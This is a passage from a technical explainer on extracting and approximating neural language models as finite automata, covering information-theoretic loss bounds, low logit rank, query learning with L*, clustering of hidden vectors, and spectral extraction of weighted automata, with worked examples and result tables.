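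The same reasoning gives a minimum loss. Let q be a PDFA or HMM with d states that approximates a source model. Its probability for a continuation y after a beginning x is

q(y|x) = Σ_s q(s|x) q(y|s) ≤ Σ_s q(y|s) = d × m(y),

where m is the average of the d distributions q(y|s) and ignores the past completely. On the source's text, no distribution that ignores the past can have a lower log-loss than H(Y). The automaton's log-loss on the continuation is therefore at least H(Y) − log₂ d, while the source's is H(Y) − I(X; Y). The difference is the KL divergence on the continuation:

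loss ≥ I(X; Y) − log₂ d.

### Copying, counting and nesting

Suppose a source model writes ten random words from a list of 100 and then repeats them in order. The repetition requires 10 × log₂ 100 ≈ 66 bits of information from the past. There are 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ possible sequences, and each needs a different continuation, so a PDFA must have 10²⁰ states at the moment the repetition starts. By the bound above, an exact HMM or WFA would need as many. An automaton with 4,096 states can store at most 12 bits, which is less than the 13.3 bits needed for two of the words. It loses at least 54 bits on the repetition, compared with 66 for an automaton that has no record of the words.

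In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) proved that a two-layer transformer can copy strings of exponential length, while a state space model (a modern relative of the recurrent network) is limited by its fixed-size state. They also found that pretrained transformers were far better than pretrained state space models at copying and retrieving information from their context.

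A rare copying task barely affects the average loss. If one text in a hundred contains such a list, the 4,096-state automaton's failure adds only about half a bit per text to the average. But the inequality also applies to any group of beginnings considered separately, and on the texts with lists the loss is still at least 54 bits.

An automaton can meet the bound and still use its capacity poorly. Twelve bits are more than enough to record whether a sentence is about firing a coach or an employee. Yet Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations*, found that replacing one word with the other hardly changed the next-token predictions of an HMM trained to imitate GPT-2 Large.

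Counting takes far fewer states than copying. If a source model writes n a's and then n b's, with n equally likely to be any number from 1 to 1,000, the b's depend on about 10 bits of information about the past when they begin. A PDFA needs 2,001 states, one for each possible number of a's so far and one for each possible number of b's still to write after the first b. Doubling the maximum roughly doubles the number of states. If n has no maximum, no finite automaton is exact, because the block of the Hankel matrix with the a's as beginnings and the b's as endings has infinitely many non-zero entries, all on its diagonal.

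The information bound can be far too low when the automaton has to keep track of length. *Towards an AAK Theory Approach to Approximate Minimization in the Multi-Letter Case* (Lacroce, Panangaden and Rabusseau, 2022) gives the Hankel matrix for a vocabulary of one token, where the entry in row i and column j depends only on i + j. If every text is exactly ten tokens long, the entry is 1 where i + j = 10 and 0 elsewhere, so the rank is 11. But the information bound allows a single state, because only one text is possible and the past therefore gives no information about the continuation.

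Nesting falls between counting and copying. An automaton that closes brackets correctly must track which brackets are open and in what order. With k types of bracket, there are kᵐ possible orders at depth m, so recording one takes m × log₂ k bits. For three types and a maximum depth of ten, that is almost 16 bits at the deepest level, and the automaton needs 1 + 3 + … + 3¹⁰ = 88,573 states to cover every depth. With one type, it only has to count the open brackets, and 11 states are enough. Because a depth limit keeps the number of states finite, *On Efficiently Representing Regular Languages as RNNs* (2024) classes language models with a bounded stack as finite-state. Recurrent networks can represent this nesting compactly by storing each open bracket in separate units instead of having a separate state for each combination.

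### Low rank in the log-probabilities

These calculations use invented source models. Measuring real models requires a matrix that can be built without knowing the task. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) study such a matrix in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*. It is similar to the Hankel matrix but based on logits, the scores that a network turns into probabilities with a softmax. The paper defines a token's logit as its log-probability minus the average log-probability over the vocabulary.

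The extended logit matrix has a row for each history (the text so far) and a column for each pair of a future (a possible continuation) and a next token. Each entry is the logit of that token after the history followed by the future. If the matrix includes all possible futures, each row contains everything needed to continue from its history.

If the only future is the empty one, the matrix has low rank because a language model computes all its logits from a vector of at most a few thousand numbers. Low rank is not guaranteed when longer futures are included. Golowich and colleagues show that even if this single-token matrix had rank 1, the rank of the extended matrix could grow exponentially with the length of the text.

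The experiments used four transformers (OLMo-1b, OLMo-7b, Llama-1b and Gemma-1b) and one state space model (Mamba-1.4b). The histories and futures came from Wikipedia, scientific papers, computer code, mathematics and web pages. The main measurement used about 10,000 histories of 50 to 200 characters from Wikipedia. It also used about 10,000 futures, which were what remained of other 200-character excerpts after a similar opening stretch was removed. For each future, it included only the 50 tokens to which the model gave the highest probability after that future alone, which still left about five billion entries. Using 200 tokens, or 50 random ones, gave similar results on smaller samples.

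The best approximation of rank r keeps the r largest singular values, and its squared error is the sum of the squares of the rest. The singular values fell roughly as a power law, with the i-th proportional to i^(−α). The exponent α was about 0.536 for OLMo-7b and also slightly above one half for most of the other trained models. For the untrained OLMo-1b, it was about 0.374.

One half is a threshold because the squared error left after rank r is proportional to

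Σ_{i>r} i^(−2α).

If α is greater than 1/2, this sum stays finite however large the matrix is, so a fixed rank can achieve any given relative error. If α is less than 1/2, the sum keeps growing with the matrix, and the rank has to grow in proportion to the matrix's size. The required rank differs enormously between the two cases because a matrix of all possible histories has exponentially many rows.

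For OLMo-7b, the fitted exponent α is 0.536, only just above the threshold of 1/2. The error falls with the rank r as r^(1/2 − α), which is r^(−0.036). If the same law holds for the infinite matrix, halving the error takes about 230 million times the rank. Golowich and colleagues extrapolate to the full matrix because the exponent hardly changed between samples of different sizes, the smallest with a sixteenth of the entries. But they also note that the exponent tends to fall slightly as the sample grows, which is a concern when it is so close to the threshold.

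The results are more encouraging when measured by the KL divergence between the model's next-token distributions over the 50 selected tokens and those recovered from each low-rank approximation. Between ranks 5 and 500, the average divergence fell with rank as a power law that was nearly the same for all sample sizes. In OLMo-1b, the divergence at a given rank dropped sharply early in training and then slowly rose.

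If the matrix has low rank, the row for one history should be close to a weighted sum of the rows for others. Golowich and colleagues used this to generate text. For each of 50 beginnings from Wikipedia, they found weights that expressed its row in terms of 40,000 other histories. They then ran OLMo-1b on those other histories, each followed by the tokens generated so far, and sampled the next token from the weighted sum of the logits. Over 15 tokens, the result was closer to the model's own predictions than an earlier training checkpoint was, or the same model limited to the last five tokens. Even histories made of shuffled tokens worked, though less well. (Fitting the weights did require running the model on the original beginning, followed by other futures.)

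A model with low logit rank also has a simple equivalent. For texts of length T, Golowich and colleagues prove that the extended logit matrix has rank at most d at every cut if and only if a time-varying linear-state model with d dimensions generates the same distribution. Such a model carries a vector x of d numbers and follows two rules:

- it samples the next token from softmax(B_t x);
- it then multiplies x by a matrix A that depends on the token and the position t.

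The proof uses d histories at each position whose rows can be combined to produce all the others. The vector x holds the weights for this combination, and the matrix A updates the weights when a token arrives. The model extends the input-switched affine network, which Foerster and colleagues proposed in 2017 as an interpretable recurrent network.

### Learning the linear-state model

Six weeks later, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) proved that an efficient algorithm can learn any language model with approximately low logit rank. The algorithm chooses contexts, queries the source model for the next-token logits for each, and produces a model that is close to the source in total variation distance. Its running time is polynomial in the rank, the vocabulary size and the text length. Samples of the source's text would not be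 enough, because models with a logit rank of only 2 can encode noisy parity, in which one bit depends, with some noise, on whether a secret selection of earlier bits contains an odd number of 1s. Cryptographers widely believe that no efficient algorithm can learn this from samples.

The theorem assumes that the approximation error falls as a large power of 1/d, where d is the rank. For OLMo2-1b, the average error in the logits fell only as about d^(−0.1), so halving it takes roughly a thousand times the rank. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the models that inspired it. However, a simplified version of the algorithm did produce a rank-4,000 model from an 8-million-parameter network trained on children's stories. The resulting model wrote mostly readable sentences, though one described an upset baby bear who "still soundly looked down the newspaper".

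### Why low logit rank does not give a small automaton

A linear-state model with d dimensions can have far more than d states, because its state is a vector of continuous numbers. Even if each number could take only two values, there would be 2^d possible vectors. For example, Golowich and colleagues prove that n + 1 dimensions are enough to copy n random bits almost perfectly. The model stores each bit in its own coordinate and reads the coordinates back in order. If each of the ten words from the earlier example is written as seven bits, 71 dimensions are enough for a task that takes a finite-state machine 10²⁰ states.

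The other obstacle is that the low rank is in the log-probabilities, while the number of states in a WFA depends on the rank of the probabilities. Taking exponentials can raise the rank as far as the size of the matrix allows. For example, these two matrices contain the same information, the first as base-2 logarithms:

| Logarithms, rank 1 | Values, rank 3 |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 4 |
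| 0, 2, 4 | 1, 4, 16 |

Every row on the left is a multiple of the second row, while the three rows on the right are linearly independent. If the pattern continues to n rows and columns, the logarithms still have rank 1, but the values have rank n.

Logit rank gives a lower bound on the number of states a PDFA needs. In a PDFA with d states and no zero probabilities, histories that lead to the same state have identical rows in the extended logit matrix, so the matrix has rank at most d. The PDFA's squared logit error is therefore at least that of the best rank-d approximation. With OLMo-7b's exponent, going from 100 to 10,000 states would lower this minimum error by only about 15%. The actual error may be much higher, because a PDFA can only repeat rows, whereas a low-rank approximation can combine them. However, squared logit error weights errors on very unlikely and likely tokens equally,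 so a PDFA with a large logit error could still have a modest KL divergence.

### How state count and rank affect learning

Experiments in the opposite direction, with networks learning from known automata, also suggest that the number of states is a poor measure of complexity. For *What Languages are Easy to Language-Model?* (2024), Borenstein, Svete and colleagues generated 2,100 random PDFAs with 2 to 16 states and 2 to 16 tokens. They sampled 20,000 strings from each and trained about 15,000 recurrent networks and 15,000 transformers of various sizes on them, then estimated the KL divergence between each automaton and the networks trained on its strings.

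"Rank" in this study means the rank of a table with one column per state, holding that state's next-token logits, not the rank of the Hankel matrix. To separate the effect of rank from that of the number of states, Borenstein and colleagues gave the same states and transitions several sets of probabilities with different ranks. They then used a regression to estimate how much the divergence changes when each property rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same.

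| Property | Recurrent networks (bits) | Transformers (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of the logit table | +4.10 | +2.99 |
| Average string length | +3.21 | +11.70 |
| Number of states | +0.68 | +0.60 |
| Entropy of the automaton | −0.88 | −7.89 |
| Size of the network's hidden state | −0.63 | −2.76 |

The number of states had a statistically significant but small effect. The effect of rank was about six times as large for recurrent networks and five times as large for transformers. Automata with higher entropy were easier to learn, perhaps because nearly random text has little structure to capture. Borenstein and colleagues did not tune the transformers for each language, and they excluded the half of the automata with the longest average strings, so the standard errors understate the uncertainty in the figures for transformers and for length.

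The effect of rank agrees with a theorem in the same paper, which shows that a network can exactly reproduce a PDFA whose logit table has rank R only if the network's hidden state has at least R numbers. Practical finite-state language models can have tens or hundreds of thousands of states, far more than the few thousand numbers in a typical network's hidden state. A network can still match such an automaton if the states' distributions are related closely enough to keep the rank low. If a builder copies each state's next-token distribution from a network, the logit table's rank is at most about the network's hidden size, however many states the automaton has. Storing the table in factored form then saves space, but it doesn't reduce the number of states that a program has to search.

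## Choosing states by merging contexts the model treats alike

Nobody can check every continuation to confirm that a source model treats two contexts alike, so builders use partial evidence to decide which contexts can share a state. Some compare the model's probabilities on a limited set of continuations. Others compare the network's internal vectors, assuming that similar vectors lead to similar predictions.

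### Querying the source model

Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm L* learns a deterministic accept/reject automaton from two kinds of query. A membership query returns whether the target accepts a given string. An equivalence query returns whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if not, gives a counterexample. L* finds the smallest correct automaton in time polynomial in its number of states.

It does not work directly on a neural language model, because it creates a new state whenever two contexts produce different outputs, and a network's probabilities for two contexts are almost never exactly equal. Weiss and colleagues therefore ignore differences up to their tolerance t. They also compare the probabilities of single tokens given their context rather than those of whole strings, because long strings all have probabilities near zero and would all count as equal.

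The algorithm fills in an observation table with a row for each context and a column for each continuation. Each entry is the probability of the continuation's last token, given the context and the continuation's earlier tokens. The table starts with one row, for the empty context, and one column for each token, including the end-of-text token, so this row is a next-token distribution.

The two-token source model from the previous discussion of measures makes a good test case. It writes two random tokens, then keeps repeating the token from two steps back with probability 0.9. Suppose t is 0.1. The algorithm proceeds as follows:

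1. It checks whether the table is closed, meaning that every row's context, extended by any one token, matches some existing row. The contexts "a" and "b" both give each token probability 0.5, just like the empty context, so the table is closed. The first proposed automaton has one state and is simply a coin toss.
2. It looks for a counterexample by sampling strings from the source and the automaton and comparing their predictions after every prefix. After "aa" the source gives a probability 0.9 and the automaton gives it 0.5. The algorithm adds "aa" and its prefix "a" as rows.
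3. It checks whether the table is consistent, meaning that contexts with matching rows still match after any one token. The empty context and "a" have matching rows, but adding an a to each gives "a" and "aa", which do not match. The algorithm therefore adds a column for the continuation "aa", which separates the two.
4. It checks again whether the table is closed. With the new column, several contexts no longer match any row, and the algorithm adds them.

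The table then has seven distinct rows. (The columns for b and the end of the text add nothing here.)

| Context | Probability of a | Probability of a after a further a |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| b | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| aa | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| ab | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| ba | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| bb | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Every longer context matches the row for its last two tokens, so an automaton with seven states is exact. The last column is essential because "aa" and "ab" give the same next-token prediction and differ only one step later. The tolerance matters just as much, because at t = 0.4 the algorithm would have accepted the coin toss.

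### Why "within t" does not define groups

Requiring contexts to have exactly equal probabilities determines how to group them, but allowing the probabilities to differ by up to a tolerance t does not. Suppose three contexts give some token the probabilities 0.30, 0.38 and 0.46, and t is 0.1. The middle context is within t of both others, but they are not within t of each other. The middle context could therefore share a state with either one, and the data give no reason to prefer one choice.

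Weiss and colleagues cluster the rows under two conditions. Any two contexts in a cluster must be within t of each other on every column, and each token must lead from all the contexts in a cluster to the same next cluster. Their program starts with rough clusters of similar rows and splits any that break the second condition. It then splits clusters until they all meet the first condition. Because these splits can break the transitions of clusters that lead to the ones being split, the program then repeats the check on transitions. A solution always exists, since giving each context its own cluster satisfies both conditions. Each cluster becomes a state, and its next-token distribution is the average over its contexts, weighted by how likely the source is to produce them.

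The algorithm can run for a very long time when the vocabulary is large, so it is allowed to stop early. In most experiments, the table held at most 5,000 contexts and 100 continuations. The algorithm handles the most likely contexts first, and if a transition has no known destination, it picks the cluster that fits best. Whenever the algorithm stops, the automaton's predictions are within t of the source's for every context in the table. This is not guaranteed for other contexts, because the equivalence check used only 500 samples.

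The program also usually ignored a new context if its last token had a probability below 0.01. Networks give small probabilities to impossible tokens, so without this cut-off the table would fill with contexts that contain them. But the cut-off means that the machine has no separate states for what the source does after a rare token.

Later methods replace the tolerance with fixed classes. *Congruence-Based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata* (Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine, 2024) analyses an algorithm that treats two distributions as equal only if they belong to the same class. One option is quantisation, which divides the range from 0 to 1 into κ equal intervals and requires each token's probabilities under the two distributions to fall in the same interval. With ten intervals, 0.30 and 0.38 fall in the same interval, but 0.46 falls in the next one. Equality of classes is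 transitive, so the groups and the smallest automaton are unique. If the number of groups is finite, the algorithm always finds this automaton.

Users can also define the classes to suit the measure of loss they care about. Two distributions might count as equal if they have the same r most likely tokens, or if they also rank those tokens in the same order. Carrasco and colleagues prove that having the same top r tokens is equivalent to a word error rate (WER) of zero, when WER is defined by comparing those tokens. An automaton that is exact for r = 1 therefore always has the same top token as the source model, though its probabilities may be far off.

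Quantisation can separate nearly equal probabilities that lie on either side of an interval boundary, while grouping others that differ more. With ten intervals, 0.399 and 0.401 count as different, but 0.301 and 0.399 count as the same. Weiss and colleagues chose a tolerance partly for this reason. But a tolerance can also fail badly, as an example from Carrasco and colleagues shows. Suppose a source with a single token continues with probability 0.4 at positions 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on, with growing gaps, and with probability 0.6 everywhere else. A one-state automaton that always continues with probability 0.5 is never off by more than 0.1. However, with t = 0.15 the source's contexts fall into infinitely many groups, because any two of the 0.4 positions are followed by different patterns of gaps. An algorithm that merges only contexts similar to each other would miss the one-state solution.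 Quantisation finds it with three intervals, since 0.4 and 0.6 both lie between 1/3 and 2/3, but not with two, which separate them.

### Query learning compared with n-grams and spectral extraction

Weiss and colleagues tested their algorithm on two-layer LSTMs. Ten had learned languages from SPiCe, a 2016 sequence-prediction competition, with vocabularies of 4 to 60 tokens. Three others had learned small automata whose behaviour depends on an unlimited history. The researchers compared the algorithm with n-gram models up to n = 6 and with weighted automata from spectral extraction, a method based on the rank of the Hankel matrix. For the SPiCe networks, the n-gram models came from five million sampled strings. The table gives the WER for the top token, with the size in brackets.

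| Network (number of tokens) | Query learning (states) | Spectral (states) | n-gram (table entries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPiCe 0 (4) | 8.4% (4,988) | 5.3% (150) | 9.6% (1,118) |
| SPiCe 2 (10) | 8.0% (962) | 26.3% (7) | 27.8% (1,111) |
| SPiCe 3 (10) | 32.7% (675) | 46.6% (6) | 46.0% (1,111) |
| SPiCe 4 (33) | 30.1% (4,999) | 45.3% (450) | 9.9% (186,601) |
| SPiCe 6 (60) | 59.3% (5,000) | 70.5% (17) | 28.5% (127,817) |
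| SPiCe 14 (27) | 44.2% (4,999) | 53.1% (100) | 7.9% (125,572) |
| Nine-state cycle (2) | 0% (9) | 0% (80) | 12.9% (63) |

Query learning did best on three small synthetic languages, SPiCe 1 to 3. For the three networks that had learned small automata, it recovered the exact states and transitions in 15 to 73 seconds. It did the same for all seven Tomita languages, a standard set of simple languages over two symbols, such as strings with an even number of each symbol. ALERGIA, an older method that merges states using only samples, came close on the nine-state cycle with a WER of 0.4%, but needed 56 states.

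The n-gram models did clearly better on the other six SPiCe languages, which include natural language. Size alone does not explain this, because with 60 tokens and an end marker, an automaton with 5,000 states stores about 305,000 probabilities, more than twice as many as the n-gram table for the same network.

The automata's sizes suggest a better explanation. For seven of the ten SPiCe networks, the automata had between 4,987 and 5,000 states, and the table could have at most 5,000 contexts, so the algorithm had merged almost none of them. It had to map any context outside the table to the best available match, even if that match was poor. An n-gram model also ignores most of the context, but it always keeps the most recent tokens, which are usually the most useful.

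### Grouping hidden vectors

A recurrent network's hidden vector determines everything the network will do next, so two contexts with identical vectors can share a state without any loss. Builders also merge contexts whose vectors are close together. They run the network on a set of texts, record the vector after every token and group the vectors, often with k-means, which chooses k centres and assigns each vector to the nearest one. This takes much less computation than comparing continuations, and it works with vocabularies of thousands of words. But a small difference between two vectors can grow with later tokens, so merged contexts are not guaranteed to lead to similar predictions.

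The simplest way to turn clusters into an automaton is to make each cluster a state and let each token lead to the cluster that most often follows. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction*, also keep the less frequent transitions. They replace each text with the sequence of clusters that the network passes through, followed by the network's final label. They arrange these sequences in a prefix tree, which has one node for each distinct beginning. They then merge nodes that end in the same cluster and have similar distributions over what follows, allowing larger differences for rarer nodes. Their program starts with two clusters and adds one at a time until the automaton agrees with the network often enough.

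The experiments used 20 networks that classify strings, trained on the Tomita languages, balanced brackets and two sets of film reviews. The probabilistic automata gave the same label as the network on 82% to over 95% of the test strings. Automata that kept only the most frequent transitions agreed on 52% to about 65%. On the IMDB reviews, the averages were 96% and 62%. The improvement is large, but there are only two labels, so 52% agreement is close to chance.

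The automaton reads clusters of the network's hidden vectors rather than the text, so the network must run first. These figures are therefore weaker evidence that an automaton could replace the network than they might seem. The network also computes its label directly from the last hidden vector, so the final cluster alone may account for part of the agreement. Dong and colleagues intend the automaton as an explanation of the network, not as a predictor. They also tested a 2018 method by Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, which uses L* to extract accept/reject automata that do read the text. Its agreement was about 3 percentage points higher on the artificial languages, but it hit the 400-second time limit on the film reviews, one set of which had a vocabulary of 20,995 words.

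*Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022) also starts from a prefix tree, but uses the network's hidden vectors to decide which nodes to merge. Two nodes merge if the network accepts both or rejects both and the cosine similarity of their vectors, which measures how nearly they point in the same direction, is above 0.99. With 300 strings of ten symbols per language, the method recovered the correct automaton for Tomita 1 to 6 every time. On Tomita 7, it averaged 99.62% accuracy, compared with 57.35% for k-means with majority voting, and found the exact automaton in three of five runs.

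The similarity threshold works much like the tolerance t. For Tomita 2, which consists of the strings "ab", "abab" and so on, plus the empty string, a threshold of 0.5 merged so many nodes that the automaton accepted only the empty string. A very strict threshold gave a correct automaton with many redundant states. For accept/reject automata, a threshold that is too strict is better than one that is too loose, because a standard minimisation algorithm can remove the redundant states without changing any decision. Exact minimisation helps less with language models, because it merges only states with identical predictions, and probabilities that come from a network are hardly ever identical.

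### Networks that merge states themselves

How long the source network is trained also affects how easy it is to find the states. Merrill and Tsilivis compared networks after 2 and 20 passes through the training data. Both versions classified every test string correctly, but on Tomita 6 the extraction needed far fewer strings from the longer-trained one. Across Tomita 1 to 6, the number of states before minimisation also tended to fall with further training. Merrill and Tsilivis suggest that training pushes the network's units towards their extreme values of −1 and 1, so vectors that represent the same state move closer together.

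A network can also end up with fewer states than the language requires. Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Representing Formal Languages*, trained recurrent networks on about 500 randomly generated languages whose smallest automata had up to 14 states. For each language, they trained a classifier to predict the smallest automaton's state from the network's hidden vector. The classifiers were not very accurate, especially for larger automata, and non-linear classifiers did no better than linear ones.

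Michalenko and colleagues merged the automaton's states one pair at a time, each time choosing the pair that raised the classifier's accuracy the most. Accuracy improved quickly within a few mergers. Having fewer categories always makes classification easier, so they also tried merging random pairs, which helped less. In a language of simple email addresses, the first merger joined two states that both read a run of the letters a to d, at different points in the address. The network apparently represented "reading letters" the same way in both places. In a language of dates, the mergers mostly joined states that represent the same position in the string.

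The smallest automaton for the training language is not always the right target for an extraction method, because the network may not distinguish some of the automaton's states. Michalenko and colleagues interpret the automaton produced by merging states as accepting everything the original accepts and possibly more.

### Missing transitions on natural text

Clusters give an automaton its states, but it also needs a transition for every pair of state and word. In natural text, most of these pairs never occur. In *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks for Natural Languages*, Wei, Zhang and Sun (2022) studied a network that sorts news titles into seven topics. They clustered the network's output distributions, rather than its hidden vectors, into 40 states. They then counted how often each word led from one state to another.

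The news titles contain 205,927 words in total and 20,317 different words. Assuming Zipf's law, under which a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, Wei and colleagues estimate that the median word occurs only about twice. So for half the vocabulary, at least 38 of the 40 states have no observed transition on that word.

They tried three ways of filling these gaps. The first column of figures shows how often the automaton chose the same topic as the network. The second shows the same measure for another network, which detects abusive comments.

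| Treatment of missing transitions | News titles | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Set all weights to zero | 26% | 57% |
| Move to every state with equal probability | 60% | 86% |
| Borrow from similar states or stay put | 80% | 91% |

The last method gives a 70% chance to staying in the current state and a 30% chance to the transitions of other states, weighted by how similar their outputs are. Two more changes raised agreement to 84% and 94%. One gives every transition an extra chance of staying in the same state, so earlier words affect the automaton for longer. This chance was 0.4 for the news titles, which still leaves only about 0.6% of the weight on a decision made five words earlier. The other change adds training sentences with some words replaced by synonyms or a marker for unknown words.

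The three rows of the table use the same network and clusters, so the whole difference between 26% and 80% comes from guesses about unobserved transitions. A builder who can still run the network can avoid guessing. For each missing pair of state and word, one can take a text that leads to the state, append the word and see which cluster the network's output falls into. For the news titles, this would take at most 40 × 20,317 runs, or about 813,000. The result would still depend on the text chosen for each state, because appending the same word to different contexts in one cluster can lead to different clusters.

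### Beliefs that fall between clusters

Clustering works best when a network's vectors form tight, separate groups, as they should if the network has learned a small deterministic automaton. The vectors may not form such groups if the text comes from an HMM, because the best predictor then tracks a probability distribution over the hidden states, and that distribution can vary continuously.

Transformers appear to represent such beliefs. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on the output of small HMMs and found that a linear function of the activations closely reproduces the belief, even when the possible beliefs form a fractal with infinitely many points. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* reports a similar structure in large language models that receive an HMM's output as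 a prompt.

In the two-state HMM from the first section, the belief that the machine is in state B is 0 after a 0, and each 1 that follows raises it, to 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. The probability that the next token is a 0 is half this belief. Suppose we cluster the beliefs by dividing their range into four equal parts, as early extraction methods did with each dimension of the hidden state. The lowest part contains only the belief 0, the second is empty, the third contains 1/2 and 2/3, and the top part contains all the rest.

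The third part causes trouble when the next token is a 1. If the belief was 1/2, it rises to 2/3 and stays in the same cluster, but if it was 2/3, it rises to 3/4 and moves to the top cluster. The builder then has three options:

- A majority vote keeps the automaton in the third cluster, because that transition occurs 60% of the time. The automaton can then never reach the top cluster. Even after a hundred ones, it predicts a 0 with probability 0.29, the average for the third cluster, instead of almost 0.5.
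- A random transition moves up with probability 0.4. The frequencies are right, but the automaton no longer records how many ones there have been, and its state no longer follows from the text.
- Splitting the cluster, as Weiss and colleagues do, restores a single path for each string at the cost of another state.

We can calculate the loss exactly as a KL divergence. The majority vote loses 0.017 bits per token, more than the 0.011 bits lost by a simpler automaton that records only whether the last token was a 0. An automaton with four states, for no ones, one, two, and three or more, loses only 0.0006 bits, and adding more states reduces the loss further.

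Four states do so well because this HMM has only two hidden states and every 0 resets the belief. With more hidden states, the number of clusters needed can grow very quickly. If we round every probability to a tenth, there are 11 possible beliefs over two hidden states, 66 over three and 92,378 over ten. Not all of them may occur in practice, but an HMM doesn't need a separate cluster for each one because it carries the belief forward as a vector.

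### Small transformers trained on formal languages

*Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (Adriaensen and Maene, 2024) uses the vector a transformer computes for each context just before its output layer as the state, since a transformer has no hidden vector that passes from token to token. A Moore machine is a deterministic automaton with a label on each state, such as "accept" or the state's own name. The method combines L* with a division of the vectors into regions. To check a proposed machine, it explores the machine and the regions side by side, starting with the shortest strings. If they conflict, it either returns a counterexample or divides a region further.

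The experiments used one-layer transformers and seven simple languages over two symbols, with three training runs per language. The training strings had 32 symbols and the test strings had 100. For five of the languages, the transformers predicted the state at the end of the test strings with 95% to 100% accuracy, and the method recovered the correct machine in every run within a third of a second. The sixth language consists of strings that begin with a 1. One of its three transformers failed to learn the rule, and one of its three extractions failed because it reached the 30-second limit.

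The seventh language was Parity, the strings with an odd number of ones. The transformers made their first mistake after 17 symbols on average, and at the end of the long strings they were right only 46% of the time. In one of the three runs, the extraction ran out of time and returned a large machine. In the other two, it returned the correct two-state Parity machine, even though the transformers did not follow it on long strings. The extracted machines agreed with the transformers on 50% of the final predictions. The search begins with short strings and had evidently stopped before reaching the lengths at which the networks fail. Recovering a small and sensible machine therefore does not prove that it describes the network.

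The extraction was more informative when the transformers had been trained only on valid strings. (Ordinary language models also learn only from examples of text, with none marked as invalid.) For the language of strings made up entirely of ones, these transformers scored 0% on the last ten positions of the test strings, but the extracted machines agreed with them 100% of the time. The machines lacked the state that a string should enter after its first 0, which showed what the transformers had failed to learn. No training string had reached that state.

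### Learning from GPT-2 under constraints

The observation table becomes enormous with a full-sized vocabulary. Closing a table with 5,000 contexts would require checking each one followed by each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, which is about 251 million contexts before any cut-off for rare tokens. *Analyzing Constrained LLM Through PDFA-Learning* (Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by studying GPT-2 only within a narrow format. A hand-written guide automaton specifies which symbols may come next at each point, and the algorithm learns a PDFA for GPT-2 restricted to those symbols.

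The restriction gives most tokens a probability of zero, which earlier algorithms handled inefficiently. The new version ignores continuations that cannot occur, so two contexts can share a state even if GPT-2's predictions for them would differ after a forbidden symbol. On random automata with about 1,000 states, it was around 24 times as fast as the standard version.

One experiment examined gender bias. The guide allowed "The man was trained in" or "The woman was trained in", followed by one of ten fields, and the PDFA kept the two most likely fields. The results changed completely depending on whether the program that converts each field into tokens for GPT-2 was set to put a space before the word. "Medicine" is a single token with the space but three tokens without it, "med", "ic" and "ine", and its probability is then the product of theirs.

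| Beginning | With a space | Without a space |
|---|---|---|
| The man was trained in | medicine 0.57, engineering 0.43 | art 0.72, math 0.28 |
| The woman was trained in | medicine 0.65, business 0.35 | art 0.80, engineering 0.20 |

An automaton extracted with the wrong setting would describe how GPT-2 continues text with the spaces missing. A fidelity test would not catch this mistake, because both columns are faithful to some version of the source model. Short words may also have an advantage in the second column, because the probability of the token "art" includes every longer word that begins with it.

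Carrasco and colleagues also tested whether the PDFA generates the same text as the constrained GPT-2 by sampling 10,000 decimal numbers between 0 and 1 from each. When the guide allowed only the ten single digits, a PDFA learned in 30 seconds generated numbers whose values (p = 0.86) and lengths (p = 0.99) were statistically indistinguishable from those of GPT-2's numbers.

The PDFA matched GPT-2 less closely when the guide allowed all 994 of GPT-2's numeric tokens, which make up about 2% of its vocabulary and often contain several digits. After 300 seconds of learning, the PDFA still matched GPT-2 when the test sorted the numbers into ten equal ranges, which in effect compares first digits (p = 0.76). With twenty ranges, the two clearly differed, because the PDFA had not reproduced the finer details of GPT-2's distribution.

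## Shrinking a weighted automaton by cutting its rank

A weighted finite automaton (WFA) can treat a context as a mixture of states, whereas a machine that merges contexts has to put each one in a single state. The builder of a WFA therefore never has to decide which contexts belong together. The smallest exact WFA has as many states as the rank of the source model's Hankel matrix, so spectral extraction shrinks the automaton by replacing this matrix with one of lower rank.

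### From queries to an automaton

Ayache, Eyraud and Goudian (2018), in *Explaining Black Boxes on Sequential Data using Weighted Automata*, apply the method to any model that returns a number for a string. They need neither its training data nor its internal vectors. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a finite set of beginnings and endings. Ayache and colleagues sample random strings, then add every prefix of each string to the beginnings and every suffix to the endings.
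2. Ask the source model for the probability of each beginning joined to each ending, and put the answers in a matrix H. For each token a, fill another matrix H(a) of the same size with the probability of the beginning, then a, then the ending.
3. Compute the singular value decomposition H = U D Vᵀ. It writes H as a sum of simple patterns, each a column multiplied by a row. The diagonal of D holds the singular values, which give the strength of each pattern. Keep the r strongest patterns and drop the others.
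4. Read off a WFA with r states. The initial weights are the row of U D^(1/2) for the empty beginning, and the final weights are the row of V D^(1/2) for the empty ending. The matrix for token a is D^(−1/2) Uᵀ H(a) V D^(−1/2).

Each row of U D^(1/2) summarises one beginning u in r numbers. The formula for token a gives the matrix that maps the summary of each u to the summary of ua with the least squared error.

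If H has the same rank as the infinite Hankel matrix and the builder keeps all of its patterns, the WFA is exact for strings of every length. Suppose a source model writes only the token a, and the text with n tokens has probability

f(n) = 0.25 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.05 × 0.9ⁿ.

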